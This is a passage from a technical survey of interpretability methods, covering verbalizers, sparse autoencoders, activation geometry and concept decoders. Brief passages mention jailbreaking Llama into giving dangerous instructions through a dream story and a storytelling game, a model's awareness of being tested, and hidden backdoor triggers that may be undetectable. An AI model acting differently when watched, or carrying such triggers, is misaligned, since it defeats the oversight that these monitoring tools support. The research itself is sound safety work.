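Relative strengths survive scaling, but training rewards a verbalizer for describing them only if this lowers the reconstruction error. For an activation H and a reconstruction u, both of length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2H·u, where H·u is their cosine similarity. A description usually fits many possible activations. If μ is their average, weighted by how likely each one is, the average error is 2 − 2μ·u. The product μ·u is largest when u points in the same direction as μ, and it then equals the length of μ. The lowest possible error is therefore

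2 − 2‖μ‖

This result from Lek and colleagues explained why "right or left" earned no reward in the earlier example. More generally, if two descriptions fit different sets of activations but the sets have the same average, the lowest possible reconstruction error is the same for both.

Words for relative strength often change the average. Suppose "verse" lies along (1, 0) and "rabbit" along (0, 1), and the activation is equally likely to point in any direction between them. If the description includes both features without indicating which is stronger, the lowest error is 0.20. If it can include "mostly verse", "about equal" or "mostly rabbit", each covering 30 degrees, the lowest error falls to 0.023. This removes about 89% of the error, the same share of variance that three words kept for a single strength. Using such words should therefore increase the existing reward, if the verbalizer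 has room for them and learns to use them.

Some information about balance does not reduce the reconstruction error, however. Suppose that "verse" and "rabbit" are equally strong in half of the cases, and that one of them dominates in the other half, with each equally likely to be the stronger. The direction is 45 degrees when they are equal and either 15 or 75 degrees when they aren't. A description that says only "balanced" or "one-sided" tells a reader whether one feature dominates, but not which one. The average direction is 45 degrees for both descriptions, so the best reconstruction is the same, and the average error is 0.13 with or without the description.

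### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues designed Flow-NLA to reward information that doesn't change the average. Its reconstructor receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activation:

x = ah + bε

Here h is the activation, ε is random noise, and a and b set the amounts of signal and noise, with a² + b² = 1. (In practice, each entry of h first gets a fixed rescaling.) The reconstructor has to estimate which part of the noisy copy x is noise. A good description helps by ruling out activations that x alone would leave possible.

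In the example with four directions, suppose the activation is "right", (1, 0), and the noise is 0.6 times the signal. Lek and colleagues take a noisy copy that equals (0.55, 0.5) when divided by a. Given this copy and no description, the probability is 51% for "right" and 44% for "up". The best guess is the weighted average of all four directions, about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "right or left" rules out "up", and the noisy copy makes "left" unlikely, so the best guess becomes (0.91, 0) and the squared error falls to 0.008. "Right or left" therefore now receives a reward.

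The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors in predicting the noise at many noise levels. When there is very little noise, the noisy copy reveals the activation, so the description hardly matters. When the copy is pure noise, the best guess is the average, as in ordinary NLA training. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, about 96% of the variation in reward between competing descriptions came from the middle half of the noise range. Over the whole range, the reward is about ln 2 (one bit) higher with the description "right or left" than with no description, because it rules out half of the possibilities.

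Lek and colleagues trained Flow-NLAs for three models and compared them with their ordinary NLAs:

| Target model | Training | Classification accuracy | Correct continuation | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
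| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA descriptions were about as informative as the ordinary ones, but they made fewer false claims and were written more clearly. They were better for predicting whether Gemma would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, but worse for the other two models. Lek and colleagues caution that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone.

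None of these tests measures strength. Flow-NLA also scales every activation to length 1, which discards the original length. Its reward should favour "one-sided" over "balanced" in a description when "one-sided" is accurate, but nobody has shown that its verbalizers learn to make such distinctions.

### Whether verbalizers report degree

No published experiment seems to test whether trained verbalizers report a feature's strength correctly. Bazzani and Mossing came close by adding directions for 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B's activations, at several multiples of the typical activation length, and having NLAs describe the resulting activations. But a second model judged only whether each description mentioned the concept, so "a hint of betrayal" and "overwhelming betrayal" would have counted equally.

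How often a concept appears across many descriptions could roughly indicate its strength. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 further away from awareness of being tested, the share of transcripts that their NLA flagged fell steadily on the three evaluations where it hadn't started near zero. They stress that these rates are relative, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

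The scale also depends on how researchers count. Here, they flagged a transcript if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. If each description independently had a 0.5% chance of doing so, this rule would flag 22% of transcripts. A 2% chance would raise this to 64%, so a fourfold increase in the chance of a mention would produce a less than threefold increase in flagged transcripts.

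There is better evidence that verbalizers' descriptions reflect whether a feature has been added or subtracted. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the released NLAs to describe combinations of activations such as "king" − "man" + "woman", where the expected answer is "queen". In about 30,000 such combinations, using activations at the words themselves, the descriptions named the expected answer 80 to 87% of the time. They often mentioned the two added words but almost never the subtracted one. However, the researchers added or subtracted every activation at full size, so the experiment doesn't show whether the description would change if only half of "woman" were added.

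A language model can sometimes compare strengths without special training. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a concept's direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations at two sentences, with different strengths, and asked the model which sentence had the stronger injection. For strengths of 7 and 3 at an early layer, the model was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better when the two strengths differed more. For injections at layers 15 to 30, it did no better than chance.

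The same researchers also found a bias that any test of verbalizers would have to avoid. When they asked the model whether it had detected an injection, it seemed to be right up to 97% of the time, but the injection had also made it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Asking which of two injections is stronger avoids this bias. The result of that comparison is mildly encouraging for NLAs, which also insert their input before the first layer, but choosing the stronger injection is easier than describing an injection's strength in words.

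### What may not fit into words

In Chalnev's arithmetic test, a number was missing from the description even though it is easy to put into words, so the verbalizer or its training must have been at fault. Text can also give precise strengths as numerals. Ordinary words such as "strong" lose precision, and a fixed number of tokens limits how much a description can convey, but the loss of length and the insensitivity to anything except the average come from how researchers train NLAs.

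Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why a description may lack useful information. The activation may not contain it, training may not reward reporting it, or the verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet. Their tests suggest that all three happen. Scores for identifying when a book was written and for naming a method the model could have used on a maths problem rose early in training but later fell, even though reconstruction kept improving, which suggests that this information did little for reconstruction. Scores for injected concepts and secret words kept rising for most of training, so more training or better methods might raise them further. Scores for guessing a blogger's age stopped improving early, perhaps because the activations contained little information about age.

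Rewarding accurate claims can also make a verbalizer less sensitive to what is in the activation. When Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a judge could confirm from the text, the descriptions became more accurate but mentioned injected concepts less often. This result fits the earlier warning by Lek and colleagues about supervision from the source text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that some information may be impossible to put into words, whatever the training. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it. They are unsure whether an NLA would find such information, though they report no sign that this limited their audits. However, a verbalizer may be able to read information that the model stores nonlinearly, which a dictionary could miss.

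A verbalizer may be able to report information that the model itself can't. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. They phrased each question in 32 ways, and for almost all of these phrasings the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the original text. However, these categories all have ordinary names, so the experiment provides little evidence about information for which no words exist.

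## What each representation keeps of geometry

Unlike a feature's strength, which describes a single activation, geometry describes how activations relate to one another: the angles and distances between them, and the paths they follow as some quantity changes. For example, as the temperature mentioned in a sentence rises, the model's activations may move gradually along a curve. Researchers call a curve, circle or curved surface of this kind a manifold.

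### Seven days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues described circular arrangements of the days of the week and the months of the year. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found the weekday circle again in Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). They gave the model 420 prompts that each stated a time and a day, and recorded the activation at the last token. When they plotted these activations along the directions of greatest variation, the days formed a ring in calendar order.

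Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the days are evenly spaced, about 51.4 degrees apart. The straight-line distance between two points separated by an angle θ is 2 sin(θ/2), so neighbouring days are 0.87 apart and the most distant pairs are 1.95 apart. Now suppose a dictionary has seven latents, each named after a day and pointing towards it. "Wednesday" then activates only the Wednesday latent, at strength 1. The lists of activations for any two days differ by 1 in two entries, so the distance between them is always √2, or about 1.41.

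| Pair | Distance on the circle | Cosine between decoder directions | Distance between lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 1.56 | −0.22 | 1.41 |
| Monday and Thursday | 1.95 | −0.90 | 1.41 |

The full dictionary still holds the angles in its decoder directions, but someone who reads only the labels and strengths sees seven equally different items. They could order the days from their own knowledge of the calendar, but they wouldn't learn whether the model spaces the days evenly or puts Saturday and Sunday closer together.

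An activation may also lie between two days, for example when a sentence is about midnight on Wednesday. If the Wednesday and Thursday latents both have a strength of 0.5, their sum is midway between the two days but slightly inside the circle, 0.90 from the centre. Raising both strengths to about 0.55 puts the point on the circle. If the dictionary could use only one latent, its closest approximation would be Wednesday or Thursday at a strength of 0.90, with an error of 0.43. The word "Wednesday" names one of the seven points but doesn't give the distances between them or describe a position between two days.

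Seven latents are more than are necessary to represent the circle, because three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can cover a whole plane, as in the earlier example. But each of the three would be active on four or five days of the week, so it would be harder to label than a latent for a single day.

### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) gives a more detailed example by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. In one prompt, lines are at most 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42. The word "tin" still fits, because with a space it brings the count to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out the number of characters.

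Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, they found ten that track the number of characters since the last line break. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. They also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions contained 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages lay along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in three of the six dimensions.

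A linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985 (the share of variance explained, as in the FVE). A curve can have an almost perfect linear readout if it advances steadily along one direction while bending in others, so this result doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the bends are useful because nearby counts would be hard to tell apart on a straight line. They see a curve in a few dimensions as a compromise between a straight line and 150 perpendicular directions, which would use too many dimensions.

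The ten latents reproduce this curve well. Two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time, and the reconstruction runs between them with slight kinks near their decoder directions. The model also uses the curve. Removing the curve's subspace from an early layer substantially hurt the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation's component in the six dimensions with the average for another count was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

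The curve also makes the next step of the computation easier to describe. The model represents the line width on a second curve, and attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when the remaining space falls in a certain range. Described with latents, the same step becomes many separate interactions. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax" on the explanation, although the latents helped them discover the mechanism. The geometric description took the researchers a lot of time and was possible partly because they already knew which quantity to look for.

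The 95% figure is for averages, and single activations may follow a simple curve much less closely. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared individual activations with a fixed helix for counts from 20 to 300. The helix gave an R² of 0.18 for the base model and 0.34 for a version trained to follow it more closely.

### How dictionaries divide up a curve

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. In compact capture, the same few latents are active across the whole manifold, and their activation strengths serve as coordinates. In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the manifold, as the seven weekday latents do. In dilution, which lies between the two, many partly redundant latents cover overlapping parts.

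The first test of TopK SAEs used artificial activations, made by adding together points from known circles, spheres, helices and other shapes. There were 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, and each dictionary had 512 latents. Compact capture worked best when about four latents were active at once. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they became diluted.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for the first of these failures. If activations can vary in more independent ways around some point than the SAE has active latents, an accurate SAE has to switch latents between nearby points, so two almost identical activations can have different lists. In the weekday example, a dictionary with one active latent must switch from Wednesday to Thursday somewhere between the two, even though the activation changes smoothly.

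The set of active latents may also describe a curve too crudely. In a ReLU SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. The area where several latents are all active is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an area can't approximate a set with a hole or a dent in it. For example, any latents that are all active on every day of the week are also active at the centre of the circle, where there is no day. How strongly the latents are active can still distinguish the centre from the days. TopK latents are less restricted, because other latents with higher activations can switch them off at the centre.

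Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They tested five designs (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents per dictionary. They then collected activations for concepts such as colour, temperature, age, weekday and year. For each concept, they picked latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explained the remaining variance. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so no small group of latents captured the whole manifold. The researchers conclude that all these dictionaries dilute manifolds.

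The years from a set of 199 prompts lie on a helix, and different latents capture different parts of it. Some respond to the last digit, so they activate once every ten years, while others carry information about the decade. A reader could combine the two to work out the year, but neither kind alone shows that 1999 and 2000 are neighbours.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry, but that this geometry is hard to see in the individual latents. The test was also demanding, because the prompts for most concepts used a fixed template, such as one that asks for the colour of a hex code, and such sentences are rare in the general text the dictionaries learned from. For some purposes, a local latent is more useful than a set of coordinates, such as using a latent for extreme heat to find texts about heatwaves.

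Bhalla and colleagues found good evidence that the model uses these shapes. When they moved activations step by step between the average positions of neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly. The curvature of these shapes may explain why steering with a single latent is often unreliable, since increasing one latent moves the activation along a straight line, which soon leaves the curve.

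### Recovering a curve from groups of latents

If a dictionary spreads a manifold over many latents, researchers can try to find the latents that belong together. The 2024 work on circles did this by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. This can fail, as the weekday example shows. Monday and Tuesday have a cosine of 0.62, but Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions even though they belong to the same circle.

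Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of active and inactive latents a probability

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after taking the others into account. If there are only two latents, both h values are zero and J is 1, the two are e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be in the same state as in different states. Latents that jointly serve as coordinates tend to have positive couplings. Latents that cover separate stretches of a curve have negative ones, because when one is active the others are not. The method therefore groups latents with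 strong couplings of either sign.

The researchers compared ways of grouping latents in a small test of nine, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the three concepts more clearly than similarity between decoder directions or correlation between the latents' strengths did.

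For a group of features, projecting activations onto the space spanned by their decoder directions showed the shape better than plotting their strengths did. This fits the weekday example, where the angles were in the decoder directions and not in the list.

The method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied to a whole dictionary without any hints. It also found a previously unknown group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But latents that respond to several concepts can make the groups less distinct, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the approach as a workaround until better dictionaries exist.

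Groups also matter for labels. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which presents the same research for a wider audience, shows two latents from opposite ends of the temperature manifold. One is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both labels may be accurate, but a reader who saw them separately would have no reason to think they belong to a single scale.

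Latents may change when researchers retrain a dictionary because different dictionaries divide the same curve in different places. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual decoder directions agreed only weakly across SAEs, but that the dictionaries agreed strongly in how they represented points on the same manifold. The earlier finding that unstable latents in GPT-2 share a subspace also supports this explanation.

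*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* trained SAEs of increasing size on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. This suggests that many features are stable directions, because if most latents were arbitrary pieces of curves, larger dictionaries would probably cut the curves more finely and lose the original pieces. However, this doesn't test whether features lie on manifolds, and latents for the seven days might be equally stable because the days are fixed points on the circle.

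### Dictionaries made of blocks

Another approach is to change the dictionary so that its basic unit is a group of directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call such a dictionary a block-sparse featurizer. It rebuilds an activation as

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

where each D is now a small set of directions, called a block, and each z is a short list of coordinates. Almost all the blocks are inactive on any given activation. In two of the three versions, the encoder computes all the coordinates and keeps the k blocks whose coordinate lists have the greatest length. As *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains, selection depends only on this length, so a whole colour circle can switch on as one unit.

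One block with two perpendicular directions is enough for the weekday circle. If Monday lies along (1, 0), Wednesday at strength 3 has the coordinates (−0.67, 2.92). The length of this vector, 3, is the strength, and its angle, 103 degrees, identifies the day. A point between Wednesday and Thursday has an angle between theirs. Coordinates can be negative, unlike the strengths in an ordinary SAE, so the block can cover the full circle.

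The individual coordinates have no meaning, because rotating the axes within a block and rotating the coordinates to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The rotation also preserves lengths, distances and angles within the block. In the version with perpendicular directions of length 1, which Fel and colleagues call Grassmannian, distances within a block also equal the distances between the block's contributions to the activation. The list of seven day names did not include these distances.

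On artificial activations made by summing known shapes, the block dictionaries recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. These activations fit the method's assumptions exactly, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold in real networks.

Fel and colleagues asked how many bits it takes to describe real activations to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because naming one block names all its directions. Choosing 10 of 10,000 blocks takes about 111 bits, while choosing 30 of 30,000 separate latents takes about 338. But larger blocks need more coordinates, and beyond some size these take more bits than the grouping saves. For the image model DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Even blocks that could use 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

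The clearest example is in InceptionV1, the image-recognition model with the cat-and-car neuron. Researchers had long known that some of its neurons each detect curves at a particular orientation, and SAE latents divided up the orientations in the same way, but more finely. A single block with 16 directions stayed active for all orientations and traced a closed loop as the curve turned. About 59% of its variance came from a component that repeats once per full turn, 18% from one that repeats twice and 12% from one that repeats three times. The component that repeats twice has the same value when a curve is turned upside down, which may explain why some neurons respond to both orientations.

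All of this evidence comes from image models, and several of the same people at Goodfire worked on both the criticism of SAEs and the new method. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) reports that in selected examples, blocks from existing methods responded to unrelated parts of images, and it tries to prevent this by using annotated objects during training. Users have to check that each block contains one concept, as they would with latents.

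### Dictionaries made of regions

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into regions. Each region has a centre and a few directions in which activations near that centre tend to vary. The method, called a mixture of factor analyzers, models activations in region k as a bell-shaped cloud with centre μₖ and covariance

C = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

The columns of Wₖ are the directions of variation in that region, and Ψ is independent noise in each entry. An activation is described by the region it is probably in and its position along that region's directions. A curve can run through several regions, each approximating a short stretch of it.

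Fel and colleagues object that a mixture treats regions as alternatives, while an activation may contain several concepts at once. Suppose a weekday contributes (3, 0) and a temperature contributes (0, 4), so that the activation is (3, 4). A mixture gives the two weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, it reconstructs (1.5, 2), and no choice of weights gives (3, 4). On their artificial sums, the mixture recovered only 38% of the variance of each shape's contribution. Keeping the mixture's regions but adding up their contributions raised this to 88%, so the mixture had found much of the right structure but combined it in the wrong way for this kind of data. In Bhalla and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a mixture explained about 55% of the variance, while most of the SAEs explained about 85%.

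### Dictionaries that use earlier tokens

Some geometry shows up only across a sequence of tokens. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations of up to 100 preceding tokens could account for as much as 80% of the variance of the current one. An ordinary SAE encodes each activation without looking at the others. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activation at token t into two parts:

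x(t) = x_predictable(t) + x_novel(t)

An attention layer computes the first part from earlier activations. The second, novel part is what the current token adds, and only this part has to be sparse.

On layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 73 to 79% of the variance, about as much as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The codes had very different geometry, though. Lubana and colleagues split the activations themselves into slowly and quickly changing parts and compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each part with the pattern in each code. On their measure, 1 means the same pattern:

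| | TopK SAE | Predictable part | Novel part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly changing activations | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Quickly changing activations | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable codes for tokens were more similar within an event than across events, while the SAE codes varied mostly with individual words. In another test, the model read a random walk on a small graph of words whose connections were specific to that prompt. The model's activations took on the graph's shape, which the predictable codes showed clearly and the SAE codes only partly.

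The drawback of the temporal method is that the predictable part isn't a short list of latents. The researchers use standard automatic labelling for the novel part, but they study the predictable part mainly by comparing tokens with one another.

### What a description keeps

Prose can describe geometry directly, for example by placing an activation halfway between Wednesday and Thursday or giving the length of a line as 42 characters. NLAs preserve such information only if their verbalizers have learned to write it. One of the few related tests uses word analogies.

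This is the "king" − "man" + "woman" test from the previous section, in which NLA descriptions named the expected word 80 to 87% of the time. The test is relevant to geometry because it relies on "king" differing from "man" in roughly the same direction and by the same distance as "queen" differs from "woman". Blasi Núñez and colleagues used 573 word pairs covering 14 kinds of relation, including capital cities, currencies, family members and past tenses.

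The verbalizer might be detecting "woman" in the mixture and then producing a related word. To check for this, the researchers looked at descriptions that mentioned neither of the two added words, and found the expected word in 91 to 95% of them. They also had the verbalizer describe the third word's activation on its own, and kept only the analogies where these descriptions never mentioned the answer. For example, they would drop an analogy if the activation for "Baghdad" alone had produced the word "Iraq". In the remaining analogies, the combination still produced the right word 77 to 82% of the time.

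These controls are convincing evidence that the verbalizer responds to the position of the combined vector. No text produced that vector, so the verbalizer can't simply have recovered a prompt. However, the result depends on the token. At the last token before the model's reply, descriptions for Llama 3.3 70B named the expected word 87% of the time, but those for the three smaller models rarely did.

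The tests are weaker evidence about whether text preserves geometry. The researchers added and subtracted the activations before the verbalizer wrote anything. A verbalizer that named the most fitting word near the resulting point would pass, even if its descriptions contained no distances or angles. The scoring looked for only one word, so it would also miss a description that placed the vector between "queen" and "princess". The relations were all straight-line differences between isolated words, so the tests did not cover circles or other curves.

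Recovering distances from descriptions requires the reconstructor, whose weights then supply much of the geometry. It can place "Wednesday" near "Thursday" because it has learned where both belong. Since NLAs discard the length of an activation, they preserve at best angles and relative distances. A more direct test would be to describe activations at many points along a known curve, reconstruct them from the text, and check whether the reconstructions still follow the curve.

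The FVE can't replace such a test. Suppose that activations have length 1 and 4,096 entries, and that the weekday circle has a radius of 0.2, so neighbouring days are 0.17 apart. At an FVE of 0.75, the typical error in the earlier example was 0.39, more than twice this distance. But if the error were spread evenly over all dimensions, it would move a point by only about 0.009 in the plane of the circle, and the days would stay in order. Conversely, if descriptions never mentioned the day, all seven days would collapse to one point. If only one activation in a hundred contained a weekday, this would lower the FVE by less than 0.001.

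## Combining dictionaries and descriptions

A dictionary measures the strength of each latent, and a description can explain how the parts of an activation fit together. Several designs try to provide both. They differ in where the number and the meaning come from, and some exist only as ideas:

| Design | Status | Source of the number | Source of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of labelled latents | Parts tested, whole untested | Dictionary strengths | Labels and the summarising model |
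| Sparse concepts with a question-answering decoder | Built and tested | Strengths of learned concepts | The decoder's answer and the concept labels |
| Named concept scored against an activation | Built and tested | Agreement between two directions | The concept's name |
| Text turned into a steering vector | Built and tested | The researcher's choice of size | An instruction or an edited description |
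| Text first, dictionary for the remainder | Hypothetical | Strengths of leftover latents | The description |
| Numbers written into the text | Hypothetical | A dictionary or the verbalizer | The surrounding sentence |
| Description suggests, dictionary tests | Used in a case study | Estimated effects of latents | The description |

### Summarising labelled latents

The simplest way to combine the two is to give a language model the labels and strengths of the active latents and ask for a summary. For the invented activation from the rhyming couplet, the model would receive "rhyming verse 5, rabbit 3, end of a line 2" and might write "A line of playful verse about a rabbit has just ended." A reader can match each phrase to a latent and look up its strength.

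Raw strengths would mislead the summarising model, because a strength of 3 may be high for one latent and low for another. Replacing each strength with its rank among that latent's own activations would help, for example "rabbit, stronger than on 95% of the tokens where this latent is active".

The summarising model never receives the activation, so anything it adds to the list, such as whether the rabbit is a planned rhyme, is a guess. Errors in the labels also accumulate. If each label has a 90% chance of being right and a summary relies on ten of them, all ten are right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. No published study seems to have tested whether such summaries are true, although one could check their claims the same way as an NLA's.

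Another option is to build the names into the dictionary. *VASAE* (2026) trains a dictionary on the usual reconstruction task but anchors its directions to the language model's vocabulary, which avoids a separate labelling step. However, a single vocabulary entry is a poor name for a concept such as "black hole".

### Sparse concepts that answer questions

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained a dictionary together with the model that reads it. (This is a different group from the one that tested the labels of GPT-2 XL's neurons.) An encoder turns each activation a into a few active concepts, and these pass to a decoder as a new vector:

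a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

The decoder is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives a′ for each token, followed by a question in ordinary language, and writes an answer. Because the encoder never receives the question, it has to keep information useful for many questions.

The encoder looks like that of a TopK SAE, but training does not require a′ to match a. A concept's strength therefore measures how much the concept contributes to the decoder's input, which may differ from how much of the original activation it accounts for.

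To train the system without labelled data, the researchers split passages of web text into three parts of 16 tokens each. Llama 3.1 8B processed the first two parts, and the decoder predicted the third from the encoded activations of the second. The dictionary had 32,768 concepts, with 16 active on each token. Nearly a third of the concepts became inactive during a run of 72 million tokens, but adding a loss that pushes inactive concepts towards nearby activations kept more than 90% in use. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama infers about a user, such as marital status.

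The decoder eventually answered questions about gender and age, which were not in the training set, about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the full activations, even though it received only 16 concepts per token. It did poorly when the researchers replaced the jointly trained encoder with a frozen SAE.

The restriction to 16 concepts hurt performance more on some harder tasks. The researchers tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the request was part of a story about a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. When a storytelling game hid the request, removing the restriction more than tripled the decoder's success rate, even though the decoder had never trained on unrestricted activations.

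More training data made the concepts easier to interpret, but only up to about 100 million tokens. With enough data, an ordinary SAE with 50 active latents had better label scores. When Huang and colleagues added a known concept to Llama's activations, the SAE's labels were also more often directly relevant. They therefore accept that standard SAEs may still be the better dictionaries.

The labels can mislead even when the decoder is right. In one example, the system prompt implied that the user was male, and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. Two of the concepts that helped the decoder had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", although neither name appeared in the conversation. The decoder could use these concepts as signs of a male user, but someone who read only the labels might look for two men in the conversation.

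Huang and colleagues also used the labels to check surprising answers. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety, but the decoder attributed about half of the refusals to legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. The researchers consider this independent evidence because the label came from other passages. However, the decoder's answer depends on the same concepts, so the two are not fully independent. The label also covers full stops, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests too, which would weaken the evidence further.

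A second check is more convincing. Llama often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder's output included references to times and dates in about 30% of these cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which shows that the association with dates affects Llama's answer.

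Tracing an answer may also require a person to read up to 256 entries, 16 concepts for each of 16 tokens, because the decoder's answer doesn't show which ones it used.

### Scoring a named concept

Researchers who already have a concept in mind can measure how well it fits an activation with Concept Lens, a method from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. The method turns the concept's name into a direction and compares this direction with the activation, so the concept doesn't need its own latent.

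In the leading example, Llama 3.1 8B has to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", it should first think of a black hole. Concept Lens works in three steps:

1. An existing method, the J-lens, estimates how a change in the activation would affect the model's later states, and ranks single tokens accordingly. Here it puts "black" in eighth place.
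2. The language model receives the original text and the token "black", and proposes complete concepts such as "black hole".
3. The researchers place "black hole" in a fixed prompt that ends with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." They record the activations during this unrelated sentence, subtract the usual values and average the rest. The result is a direction for "black hole".

The score of a concept is

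score = m × (c · q)

Here q is the original activation after the J-lens converts it to the model's final layer and normalises it. The vector c is the concept's direction after the same conversion, scaled to length 1. The constant m is the same for every concept and token.

This number is good for ranking concepts but isn't a strength in the dictionary's sense. Because of the normalisation, doubling the activation doesn't change any score. The scores also don't divide the activation among the concepts. Suppose q is (1, 0), m is 1, and the directions for "black hole" and "neutron star" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The scores are 1 and 0.8, although "black hole" alone accounts for the whole activation. A dictionary with these two latents could give "neutron star" a strength of zero.

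The researchers tested Concept Lens on 2,400 sentences that hint at an intermediate concept without naming it, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The right concept was among the top ten for 36.6% of sentences on average, and for 54.5% with another token-ranking method, the R-lens. With Template Lens, which scores a fixed list of concepts, the figure was 21.7%. The scoring was somewhat lenient, because a concept counted if it reached the top ten at any of several middle layers.

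Most failures came from the search for candidates. When the researchers added the right concept to the list themselves, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99% of cases. The method is therefore more reliable for checking a concept that someone suggests than for finding one. An NLA's description could supply candidates, but the experiments didn't test this.

There is also good evidence that the directions represent whole concepts. The researchers split 500 single-token words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and derived a direction from each pair. In 98 to 99.8% of cases, this direction was closer to the original word's direction than to any other word's in the set. Averaging the two pieces' directions worked at most 67% of the time. Replacing one concept's direction with another's also shifted the models' answers towards the replacement.

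### Turning text into a steering vector

Text can also specify a change to an activation. The text determines only the direction of the change, and the researcher chooses its size. The rabbit and reward edits worked this way, with a new vector for each case.

In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model to produce such vectors from instructions. For example, the model takes an instruction to use C++ syntax and a request to explain how to sort a list, and it outputs a vector that the researchers add to the activations of a Gemma 2 model. They trained the second model so that the steered Gemma produces a prepared answer. The roughly 16,000 training instructions came from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so the dictionary supplied the concepts, but the method did not use its directions.

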